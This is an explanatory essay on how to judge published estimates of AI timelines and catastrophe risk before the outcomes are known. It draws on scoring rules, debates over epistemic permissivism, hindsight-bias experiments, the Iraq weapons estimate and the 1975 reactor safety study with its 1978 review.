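# Judging organizations' AI timeline and risk estimates before the outcomes are known

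## What it means to judge an estimate before the outcome is known

Several organizations that fund, build or study artificial intelligence (AI) have published estimates of when very capable AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. People in the field call an estimate of when it will arrive a timeline, which usually gives a probability for each year. Estimates of catastrophe are more often a single percentage. Critics have called some of these figures unreasonable, although the events have not happened yet and may never happen.

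Suppose a foundation publishes a report that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2070 at 5%, roughly the figure in a 2021 report from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. A critic who favors 20% replies that 5% is indefensible. Some years pass without a catastrophe. The foundation's defenders cite this in support of the estimate, and the critic replies that 2070 is still far off. It is hard to say whether either side could offer anything that should convince the other.

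### What scoring can and cannot settle

Forecasters normally settle such disagreements by waiting until the question resolves, meaning that its outcome is known and the forecasts can be scored. They then check, among other things, calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten happens. Calibration is measured over many forecasts, so it can't be used to judge a single one. A well-calibrated forecaster can also be uninformative. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

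The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, can be calculated for a single forecast or averaged over many. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and announces q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is smallest when q equals p, so she minimizes her expected score by announcing p.

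For the foundation's 5% and the critic's 20%, the numbers come out like this:

| Outcome | Score for 5% | Score for 20% | Estimate the outcome favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 5%, by 0.95/0.80, about 1.2 to 1 |
| Catastrophe | 0.9025 | 0.64 | 20%, by 0.20/0.05, or 4 to 1 |

The last column compares how probable each estimate made the outcome that occurred. If 2070 passes without a catastrophe, that is very weak evidence for the foundation's 5% over the critic's 20%, even though the foundation's score is sixteen times better. A reader who had thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should now favor 5% by about 54 to 46. Even if 20% had been the correct figure, the foundation would get the better score four times in five. No catastrophe in the first half of the period is weaker evidence still, favoring 5% by about 1.08 to 1 if the risk is spread evenly.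 Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take eighteen independent questions with the same pair of estimates and no catastrophe in any of them.

A catastrophe would be better evidence, though 4 to 1 is not proof, and if the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) observes that many of the questions people most want answered about AI resolve only when it is too late. He also describes how a track record can mislead in the meantime. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of striking each year, so that it takes fifty years to arrive on average. Until it does, forecasters who say roughly 0% have a better record than those who correctly say 2%. Under the Brier score, after 49 quiet years the 2% forecaster has a total penalty of about 0.02 and the 0% forecaster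 has none. If the disaster strikes in year fifty, the totals become about 0.98 and 1, and the 2% forecaster finally has the better score.

Two more of the difficulties Sempere raises apply directly to the foundation. The first is that a high estimate may prompt people to reduce the risk, in which case reaching 2070 without a catastrophe would not show that the estimate was wrong. One could ask for the probability assuming that nobody takes precautions, but if somebody does, the outcome can't settle that question. The second is defining the event. "Existential catastrophe" covers both human extinction and a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, and Sempere asks how anyone is to specify those prospects. A foundation and a critic who have different events in mind may give different estimates without disagreeing.

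### Four charges that critics run together

Someone who calls an estimate unreasonable may mean that it was inaccurate, poorly supported, stated too confidently, or misused. Proving one of these criticisms often does not prove another.

A critic can't show that a probability is inaccurate before the outcome is known. "Inaccurate" can mean that the probability scored poorly, which requires an outcome, or that it was far from the event's real chance, which nobody observes even afterwards.

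A critic can still read the foundation's report and check whether its evidence and reasoning support the 5% estimate. But how well an estimate is supported doesn't settle whether it is accurate. A foundation that picked its number at random might happen to be right, and a careful team might be wrong because a crucial fact came to light only later.

The complaint about confidence is easy to confuse with a complaint about the number. A gambler may give 50% to heads on a coin after watching ten thousand tosses, and 50% to one side in a chess match between two strangers. The probabilities are equal, but one piece of news about the players would shift the chess figure a long way and hardly anything would shift the coin. If the foundation's own inputs allow anything from 0.5% to 40%, a bare "5%" misleads readers about how firm the work is, even if 5% is a fair middle value. (Critics also say "overconfident"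 of a probability that is too close to 0 or 100%. That is an objection to the number, and they need to show that the evidence doesn't support it.)

Using an estimate badly means making a poor decision with it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, treats a forecast as only one input to a decision, alongside values, constraints and tolerance for risk, so two people who accept the same forecast may act differently. The foundation could have a sound estimate of 5% and still spend its money foolishly. Estimates of 5% and 20% might also justify the same grants, in which case the disagreement matters less than either side supposes.

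In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, the philosopher Richard Feldman distinguishes reasonable action from reasonable belief. Two travelers on the way to an important meeting reach a fork that is not on their map. One goes left and the other goes right. Both choices are reasonable because standing still would be worse, but neither traveler is justified in believing that the chosen road is the correct one. Feldman also describes a hostage who may be more likely to survive if he believes he will go free. That benefit is not evidence that he will go free. Similarly, an estimate is no better supported because it helps an organization raise money or reassure a regulator.

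In the cases that follow, an estimate is unreasonable if the organization should not have given it on the evidence and time it had, whether or not it turns out to be accurate. Poor support or misplaced confidence can make an estimate unreasonable, but bad luck can't. Feldman warns against using "reasonable" so weakly that it covers anyone who avoids flagrant blunders. He also distinguishes reasonable people from reasonable beliefs, since a generally reasonable person can hold an unreasonable belief. An organization's good reputation is therefore a weak defense of a particular estimate.

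### Standards a critic can apply now

One way to judge an estimate is by how its authors made, reviewed and reported it, rather than by what happened afterwards. This is called process-based evaluation.

Another test is how well the estimate fits the evidence its authors had, or could have found with ordinary effort, on the date they made it. The date matters because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was.

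A critic can also compare the estimate with those of skilled forecasters, usually superforecasters. These are people whose forecasts were unusually accurate in past tournaments, where most questions resolved within a year or two. If their estimate differs greatly from the organization's, the gap needs an explanation, but it doesn't by itself show who is wrong.

The people who made an estimate may also have a record on questions already resolved, which gives some idea of how far to trust them on questions that are still open.

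People trust skilled forecasters and past records because of results on short-range, well-defined questions, and it is unclear how well either guides judgments on long-range, vague ones. Sempere suspects that the habits that win short-range contests, such as expecting things to change more slowly than people think, could do harm in forecasts that span decades. He adds that good forecasters disagree with one another. His own group, Samotsvety, expected more transformative change from AI than the forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute chose for its survey of existential risks. Sarma and colleagues say that no data show how to weigh AI researchers' knowledge of the subject against superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

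A forecaster's success on AI benchmark questions may also be little help in judging her timeline. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. But someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor proxy for high-level machine intelligence can expect the same gains and still hold a long timeline.

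### One reasonable probability, or a range of them

Philosophers have argued for some twenty years over a question that underlies all of these standards. Given a body of evidence, may a rational person assign exactly one probability, or any of several? Uniqueness is the view that there is at most one rational attitude, and permissivism is the denial of that view. Roger White's 2005 paper "Epistemic Permissiveness" started much of the current debate, and Feldman's essay named the Uniqueness Thesis.

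Feldman imagines a detective who has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and equally strong evidence that Righty did, and who knows that only one of them is guilty. He says she should suspend judgment rather than believe either is guilty, because the evidence against one suspect is also evidence in favor of the other. If two detectives disagree because they weigh the clues differently, he asks what reasons they have for their weights. They can compare any reasons they have, but if they have none, they have no good reason for their conclusions either.

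White worries that belief would be arbitrary, as Jackson and LaFore recount in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*. If the evidence permits a person to believe either a claim or its opposite, then something unconnected with the truth decides which she believes, and she could switch between them at will. The intuition may be even stronger for probabilities. In *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?* (2023), a debate among Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield, the two defenders of uniqueness ask readers to imagine a weather forecaster who reports both a 40% and a 60% chance of showers for the same afternoon.

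Permissivists reply that thoughtful people do reach different conclusions from the same material. Miriam Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, borrows the philosopher Gideon Rosen's example of paleontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. They read the same books and papers, so small differences in what each knows can't plausibly explain the whole dispute. On her account, they have different epistemic standards, or ways of forming beliefs from evidence, and each expects their own standards to lead toward the truth. She also asks what could make one exact number correct. Nobody can say how many black ravens a person must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black, and she doubts that being rational would equip anyone to find out. Thomas Kelly, who defends permissivism against White in a paper listed in his *Online Papers*, appeals to a trade-off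 between believing truths and avoiding errors. He thinks people who weigh those aims differently may rationally respond to the same evidence in different ways.

Different starting points show most clearly how this could happen to the foundation and its critic. In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with a prior probability and multiplies its odds by a factor for the strength of the evidence. Suppose the foundation starts at 1.3% and the critic at 5.9%, and both agree that what they have seen is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The foundation then arrives at 5% and the critic at 20%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, so their whole dispute is about the prior. Jackson and LaFore note that the orthodox subjective version of this theory allows rational people to start from different priors. Feldman would ask each side to justify its prior, which is a fair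 demand, but it is not clear how anyone could do so for an event with no precedent.

Schoenfield's example in the three-way debate is also a distant event, rain in Honolulu exactly a hundred years from now. She says people have no precise probability for it, and that a range such as 40% to 70% describes their state of mind better. She notes that her opponents can naturally reply that a correct number may exist without anyone knowing it, just as a machine holds a definite number of gumballs that nobody has counted. She thinks the comparison fails because it is much harder to say what the unknown probability would be a fact about.

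If uniqueness holds, meaning that the evidence supports only one estimate, a critic can show that 5% is wrong by showing that the evidence supports 20%. If the evidence permits a range, 5% and 20% may both be allowed, so the critic has to show that 5% falls outside the range. Rosen, whom Schoenfield quotes, says of people accused of being unreasonable that "it should be possible to locate their mistake". The mistake might be overlooking a published data set, or it might be incoherence, which means giving probabilities that together break the rules of probability. For example, a report that counted extinction as a catastrophe but gave 5% to catastrophe by 2070 and 8% to extinction by 2070 would be incoherent whether or not uniqueness holds.

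Permissivism defends an estimate less well than it may seem to, because it holds only that some bodies of evidence permit more than one attitude. The foundation still has to argue that its own evidence is of that sort, and evidence that permits both 5% and 20% need not permit 0.01%. Permissivism is also relevant only when both sides have the same evidence. In Feldman's example, two people go to bed with different weather forecasts because one of them stayed up for the late news, and each is reasonable given what they heard. Similarly, a critic writing in 2026 about a 2021 estimate has evidence that wasn't available when the estimate was made.

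Uniqueness doesn't make the critic's work easy either. It implies that if the one rational figure is 6%, then 5% is irrational, and so is almost every published estimate. Calling an estimate irrational in this strict sense is therefore a weak criticism. To show that a particular error was serious, the critic would still have to say where the reasoning went wrong and how far the error moved the number.

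## Experiments on hindsight bias, and attempts to remove it

A critic who judges an old estimate by the evidence available at the time has to imagine not knowing what happened later. Psychologists have spent fifty years measuring how badly people do this.

The founding experiments are those of Baruch Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). In the first, students at two Israeli universities read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the passage and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with a sentence added, which presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened. For three of those groups the sentence was false. The English-speaking students gave these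 average answers:

| Outcome of the war | Students told no outcome | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The figures in the last column add up to about 171%, although at most one of these outcomes could have occurred. Students judged an outcome more likely when they had been told it happened.

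Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the estimate rose in every one, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.78 on a seven-point scale of relevance, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

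A rise of this kind is not always a mistake, since learning who won may teach a reader something about colonial wars. It is also hard to judge, because a unique event has no known probability to check the answers against. Fischhoff's next two experiments avoid this problem by setting tasks that have a right answer. He told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points above those of students who did not know. Another 94 had to guess the answers of students elsewhere who had not heard the outcome, and those who knew it guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. In both experiments, knowing the outcome moved people's answers away from the right one. A critic who says what an organization should have seen in 2020 is attempting the same task.

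People misremember their own forecasts too. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, 119 people gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip. Between two weeks and six months afterwards, the researchers asked them to recall their numbers. They remembered their probabilities as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events that had not.

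The average effect of hindsight bias is modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likelier. They estimated that the bias would change nobody's decision in some situations, and at most 7% to 27% of people's decisions in others. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which is about the same size. Recent attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The bias is probably real, since so many other studies support it, but a critic's knowledge of later events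 doesn't prove that the criticism depends on that knowledge.

### From the probability to the verdict

Hindsight bias distorts people's judgments of how likely an outcome looked beforehand. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the decision maker could not have known the result, and it persists when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate a physician's decision to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable) and were told to judge the thinking behind it. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Both versions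 gave the risk as 8%, so the lower rating could not have come from students revising the risk.

The first experiment had only twenty participants, and each saw both versions, so some remembered their first rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people who each saw only one version (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). The gap was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Even among participants who said outcomes should not count, it was 0.64 standard deviations.

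A legal experiment more closely resembles a dispute about a risk estimate. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. An operator to watch the bridge through the winter would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage. Hiring the operator was therefore worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past sixty years, about 8%, and had never risen as high as the new bridge.

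Some participants heard this as a planning hearing before any flood, and 24% of them (6 of 25) voted to hire the operator. The others heard it as a trial, held after the city had hired nobody, a barge had lodged under the bridge, and a bakery had flooded. Of the trial participants, 57% (29 of 51) found that the city should have hired the operator. Some of the difference may be because people think about blame in a trial more than in a hearing. But the trial participants also gave higher probabilities for the flood, as hindsight bias would predict.

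### When only partial news has arrived

In all these experiments, the events were already over. Nobody can yet look back on the arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) or on a catastrophe, but people have seen striking early developments. Someone who has used today's models and is asked what was foreseeable in 2020 already knows some of what happened next.

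*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes an experiment in which participants watched or read about a short sequence of events and, as it went on, estimated how likely a particular ending was. After learning the ending, they tried to reproduce their earlier estimates. They recalled the shape of the curve well, including the jumps in their confidence, but placed each jump too early. Someone who became convinced in 2023 that AI was advancing fast may similarly recall being nearly convinced in 2020, and think that any competent forecaster should have been.

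The relevance ratings in Fischhoff's first experiment suggest that knowing the outcome also changes which evidence seems relevant. In 2020 a reader could find evidence that larger language models kept improving and evidence that earlier waves of enthusiasm about AI had ended in disappointment. Today the evidence of improvement looks like the signal and the rest looks like noise. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor whom Fischhoff quotes, observed that before an event the same signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". Roese and Vohs cite studies in which hindsight bias grew as time passed after the event. They suggest that the best time to look back may be within hours, which is long past for critics of a 2020 forecast.

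Partial news should still change anyone's current timeline, and it can settle narrower questions that forecasters answered in advance. Suppose that in 2020 one forecaster gave a 20% chance that a machine would pass some examination by 2025, and another gave 60%. If a machine passed, the result favors the second forecaster by 3 to 1, and nobody has to reconstruct what either of them believed in 2020. Hindsight bias becomes a problem when critics use the news to decide what an estimate should have been on a question that nobody had asked at the time.

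### Remedies, and how well they work

Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier studies in which urging people to try harder, or rewarding them for unbiased answers, also failed.

Arguing for the opposite outcome has better support. Roese and Vohs call it consistently effective. In one study they describe, physicians who knew the correct diagnosis of a case had to give a reason why each rival diagnosis might have been true, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. Guilbault and colleagues, however, found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. They grouped all such attempts together, so ineffective warnings may have masked the benefit of a technique that works. How the technique is applied also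 matters. Kamin and Rachlinski had a judge tell some jurors to think of ways the flood might not have happened, and 56% of them still found against the city, compared with 58% of jurors without the instruction. Those jurors only had to think of alternatives, whereas the physicians had to state reasons. Roese and Vohs also advise stopping at two or three alternatives, because struggling to find a tenth can persuade people that the actual outcome was inevitable. A critic of a timeline from 2020 might write down two ways progress could have stalled by now, and then ask whether the estimate still looks foolish.

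Records written at the time completely remove one problem, because a dated report shows what its authors predicted, whatever they or their critics now remember. Such records do less to correct the weight people give to each fact. The Duluth file included a memorandum from the city's disaster commission, written before the flood. The commission warned that ice or debris under the bridge could cause flooding and recommended considering a winter operator. Everyone in the experiment heard about the memorandum, yet three quarters of those judging beforehand thought the operator was not worth the money, so the memorandum alone cannot show that the city was negligent. Someone searching the archives of 2020 for warnings about AI will find some, but a fair search would also count the warnings from that year that came to nothing.

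The most direct way to prevent hindsight bias is to keep reviewers from learning what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide on negligence before they learn the outcome. They think this may be the only way to eliminate the bias completely, but jurors would guess that there had been an accident, since otherwise there would be no trial. This would be even harder for past AI estimates, because every qualified reviewer knows what has happened in the past few years. An organization can get the same benefit by commissioning its reviews when it publishes the estimate, before anyone knows the outcome.

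Forecasters can also practice by "past-casting", in which they read documents from before some date, forecast a question that has since resolved, and get a score immediately. Sempere mentions an app for this and calls it an imperfect shortcut. In five experiments that support the idea, Fischhoff found that people who didn't know an outcome gave it the same probability whether he described the event as past or future. Historians do something similar when they infer what happened where no documents survive. *Predicting The Past* (2026) argues that they should do so openly and learn why some of these inferences are more accurate than others. All of this requires people who don't know the answer, which is easy to arrange for an obscure provincial election but nearly impossible for the release of ChatGPT.

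Language models offer a possible way to avoid hindsight bias, since a model trained only on text from before 2020 contains no information about later events. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) found that ordinary models used later information when predicting companies' risks from old earnings calls and election winners from candidates' biographies. Prompts telling the models to disregard that information did not reliably solve the problem, much as Fischhoff's instructions failed with his students. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) instead trained a series of models, each on text available up to a different date.

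Even then, later information can leak in, because a web page with an old date may have been edited recently. If the model can search the web, a date filter may let such pages through. The question itself can also reveal the answer, because people in 2026 choose to ask about the developments of 2020 that turned out to matter. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that such leaks make it hard to trust tests of models on past events. A model without leaks could indicate what the text of 2020 made likely, but a poor forecast from a small model would still be weak evidence about what a careful human team should have concluded.

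### A wrong conclusion and the confidence attached to it

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. Official inquiries blamed poor analysis. In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2006) objected that the inquiries had largely assumed that such a bad result must have come from bad reasoning, which is an example of outcome bias.

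Jervis thought the agencies' central conclusion, that Iraq's weapons programs were continuing, was the most plausible one available. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, had concealed a nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War, and had obstructed inspectors for years afterwards. Few people guessed that Saddam Hussein would behave this way with nothing left to hide. Jervis faulted the agencies for expressing high confidence when recent direct evidence was thin and much of their case was inferred from Iraq's past conduct. He believed that better analysis would have made them less sure without leading them to the opposite view.

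To illustrate with numbers that are not his, the evidence might have justified 70% confidence when the agencies conveyed something like 95%. Both figures favor the false conclusion, but the lower one would have given policymakers a 30% chance of error to plan for, instead of about 5%.

Jervis also knew the outcome, so his own verdict may be hindsight. But the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had the same files, dissented from the nuclear judgment in the estimate itself and called the evidence inadequate. This is the best evidence that the more cautious view could be reached without hindsight. A reader in 2002 could also have asked how much of the case would remain without its weakest source, or whether the agencies had treated a failure to find weapons as evidence that they were well hidden. Neither question requires knowing the outcome, so a reader can ask similar ones about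 an AI forecast today.

### When "that is hindsight" is the wrong defense

Once hindsight bias is widely known, organizations can misuse this research to dismiss any criticism that follows bad news, even when the criticism is correct.

Outcomes are sometimes evidence of the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey accept this for cases in which the decision maker knew things that the person judging the decision doesn't. If an organization keeps its reasoning private and its forecasts fail repeatedly, outsiders can reasonably suspect the reasoning. Failed forecasts are much weaker evidence of bad reasoning when the organization has published its evidence and arguments, because critics can then examine those directly. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, says that courts have never systematically considered when an outcome counts as evidence about the decision behind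 it, and that they handle such evidence in a "scattershot fashion".

Hindsight bias can't explain a criticism that someone made before the outcome was known. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published his critique of Open Philanthropy's 2020 report on AI timelines in 2021, so what AI systems did later could not have influenced his objections. Readers still have to check each objection against the evidence available at the time, because some critics object to everything, and a few of their complaints will look prescient by chance.

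## The 1975 reactor safety study, faulted before Three Mile Island

In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declared that it no longer considered its own estimate of the risk of reactor accidents reliable. It did so because a review group had found serious faults in how the estimate was made and reported. No large American power reactor had melted down by then, so hindsight bias cannot explain the decision.

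The estimate comes from the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call by its report number, WASH-1400. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, began the study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 60 people worked on it over three years. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the NRC's historian, describes the motives for the study as partly technical and partly political. A 1957 study had calculated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people, and opponents of nuclear power often cited it. The agency's leaders hoped Rasmussen would show how unlikely such an accident was, and they expected him to confirm the customary figure of one in a million.

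### How the team reached its number

Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure and works forward. Suppose a large cooling pipe breaks. The analyst asks whether the plant still has electric power, then whether the emergency cooling works, then whether the containment building holds. Each question adds a fork, and each path through the tree is an accident sequence. If the pipe breaks once in 10,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, the sequence that ends in melted fuel has a one in a million chance of happening each year.

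A fault tree starts from a failure and works backward to its causes. In the team's own example, the failure is a loss of electric power to the safety systems. These systems need alternating current to run and direct current for their controls. Losing either one causes the failure, so the analyst adds the two probabilities, 0.001 and 0.001, to get 0.002. Alternating current can come from the grid or from diesel generators on the site. It fails only if both sources fail, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. With invented figures, a 2% chance of losing the grid and a 5% chance that the diesels don't start would give 0.001.

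Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. If there is also a 0.1% chance of a storm that brings down the grid and floods the diesels, the probability of losing alternating current doubles. Engineers call this a common cause failure. In a plant with several layers of backup, one overlooked common cause can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

The team put the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. It gave the uncertainty as a factor of 5 in either direction, or from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000. The estimate was much more pessimistic than one in a million. For the 100 reactors the team expected by 1980, it came to one chance in 200 each year. The team also traced most of the risk to small leaks, human error and other seemingly minor events, and comparatively little to the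 catastrophic pipe break that regulators had concentrated on.

The study's publicity emphasized how small the risk was. Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman at the time of the withdrawal, quoted the press release of October 30, 1975 in a statement to Congress. The release described nuclear plants as about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and put the yearly chance of a person living near one dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion. The NRC's chairman in 1975 called the report "a soundly based and impressive work". The study's executive summary compared the chance that 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people with the chance that a meteorite would.

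These comparisons counted only people who would die soon after an accident, as the summary noted in a footnote. By the team's figures, an accident with a one-in-a-million yearly chance at a given reactor would kill fewer than ten people soon after it happened and cause about 170 cancers a year, mostly over the next few decades.

### What the Lewis group found

After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study, particularly its summary, the NRC appointed seven reviewers in July 1977. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, led them. Some of the reviewers had previously criticized the study, and some had defended it.

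After a year's work, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that they could not tell whether the study's core-melt probability was too high or too low. Some of the study team's choices overstated the risk. The team gave operators little credit for improvising, although operators had saved the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama during a fire in 1975, and it often used regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions. Other choices, such as a weak treatment of common-cause failures, understated the risk, and the team might also have missed whole accident sequences. The review group could not add up these errors, but it was certain that the study's error bounds, a factor of 5, were too narrow. It could not produce a better number in the time it had.

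Reactors had not run long enough to show how often their parts fail, so the team borrowed failure rates from other industries. The group thought this was the best option available, but some of the team's probability distributions rested on only a few observations. The team did not always carry the resulting uncertainty through to the final answer. The team also studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without widening the range. One of the two had an automatic pump shutoff that made one type of meltdown ten times less likely, and many of the others lacked it.

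The group criticized the statistics more harshly. Operators insert control rods to stop a chain reaction, and the study team wanted the probability that three neighboring rods would all fail. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, the probability for three is 10⁻⁴ cubed, or 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred causes the other two rods to fail, the probability is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁶. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took the square root of their product, 10⁻⁹. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The lower figure was absurdly small, and there was no reason to think the true value lay halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the same bounds gives about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher.

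The team had also calculated how likely the Browns Ferry fire was to have ended worse. Four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours because their shared air supply ran out. The team instead assumed that such valves fail at random, with five and a half hours as their average life, and got a 63% chance of an earlier failure. The group observed that, by the same method, a car that goes 250 miles on one tank of gas has about a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

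The reviewers also did not believe the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes, which can make several parts fail at once, added almost nothing to the risk. Part of the earthquake analysis used the same square-root method as the control-rod analysis, although an earthquake shakes the whole plant.

Few outsiders could have found these problems, because the report was so hard to follow. It was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and anyone checking a calculation had to trace it from the main report through one appendix after another. The group acknowledged that an untraceable calculation may still be correct, but complained that other engineers could not confirm that it was.

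Reviewers who did find errors often got poor answers. Many reviewers of the 1974 draft had asked the team to label the deaths in its charts as early deaths, but it didn't. Others worried that a meltdown would contaminate groundwater, and the team replied that a river receiving the water would stay well below the legal limit. The group recalculated this with the team's own numbers and got ten times the limit. One company told the group that it had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 remained in the final version. But the group thought many other comments didn't deserve attention.

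It judged that the executive summary, written for the public in a "generally soothing tone", described the report poorly. The NRC later acknowledged that the summary had presented very low probabilities with more assurance than the calculations allowed.

The group also praised the study as a substantial advance. It thought the method of event trees and fault trees was sound, and considered the result the most complete picture of reactor accidents then available. It particularly valued the ranking of accidents by importance. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had so far established.

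### What the Commission withdrew

The NRC's response on January 18, 1979, rejected only parts of the study, though people often remember it as rejecting the whole. According to the text Hendrie sent to Congress, the Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary, agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, and no longer regarded the numerical estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to keep using parts of the study where the data were adequate, and it supported wider use of the method in regulation. The staff could compare designs, for example, but could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for a decision. Anyone who asked for a copy of WASH-1400 would now receive the Lewis report with it.

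The study had done limited practical damage, and its estimate had served more to reassure people than to set safety rules. A staff survey from December 1978, which the NRC lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979) later circulated, identified only three uses of the study that needed reconsidering. It also found that most of the agency's letters on the subject did not explain how uncertain the results were.

### Three Mile Island and the record since

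On March 28, 1979, ten weeks after the statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though little radioactivity reached the public.

Rasmussen's team had named routine disturbances, small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to these risks. The Three Mile Island accident made the study look prescient. The NRC blog post *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) describes it as "rescued by a major reactor accident", and Wellock also thinks the accident restored its credibility. Three Mile Island supported the study's ranking of accidents, but the objection to its error bounds remained just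 as valid.

The core-melt figure is harder to assess. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by March 1979. At the central figure of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a meltdown by then was about 2.5%, and at the team's upper bound of one in 4,000 it was about 12%. The accident therefore counted somewhat against the central figure. American reactors have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years without a second meltdown. The central figure gives a 22% chance of at least one meltdown in that time, so the American record is no longer surprising.

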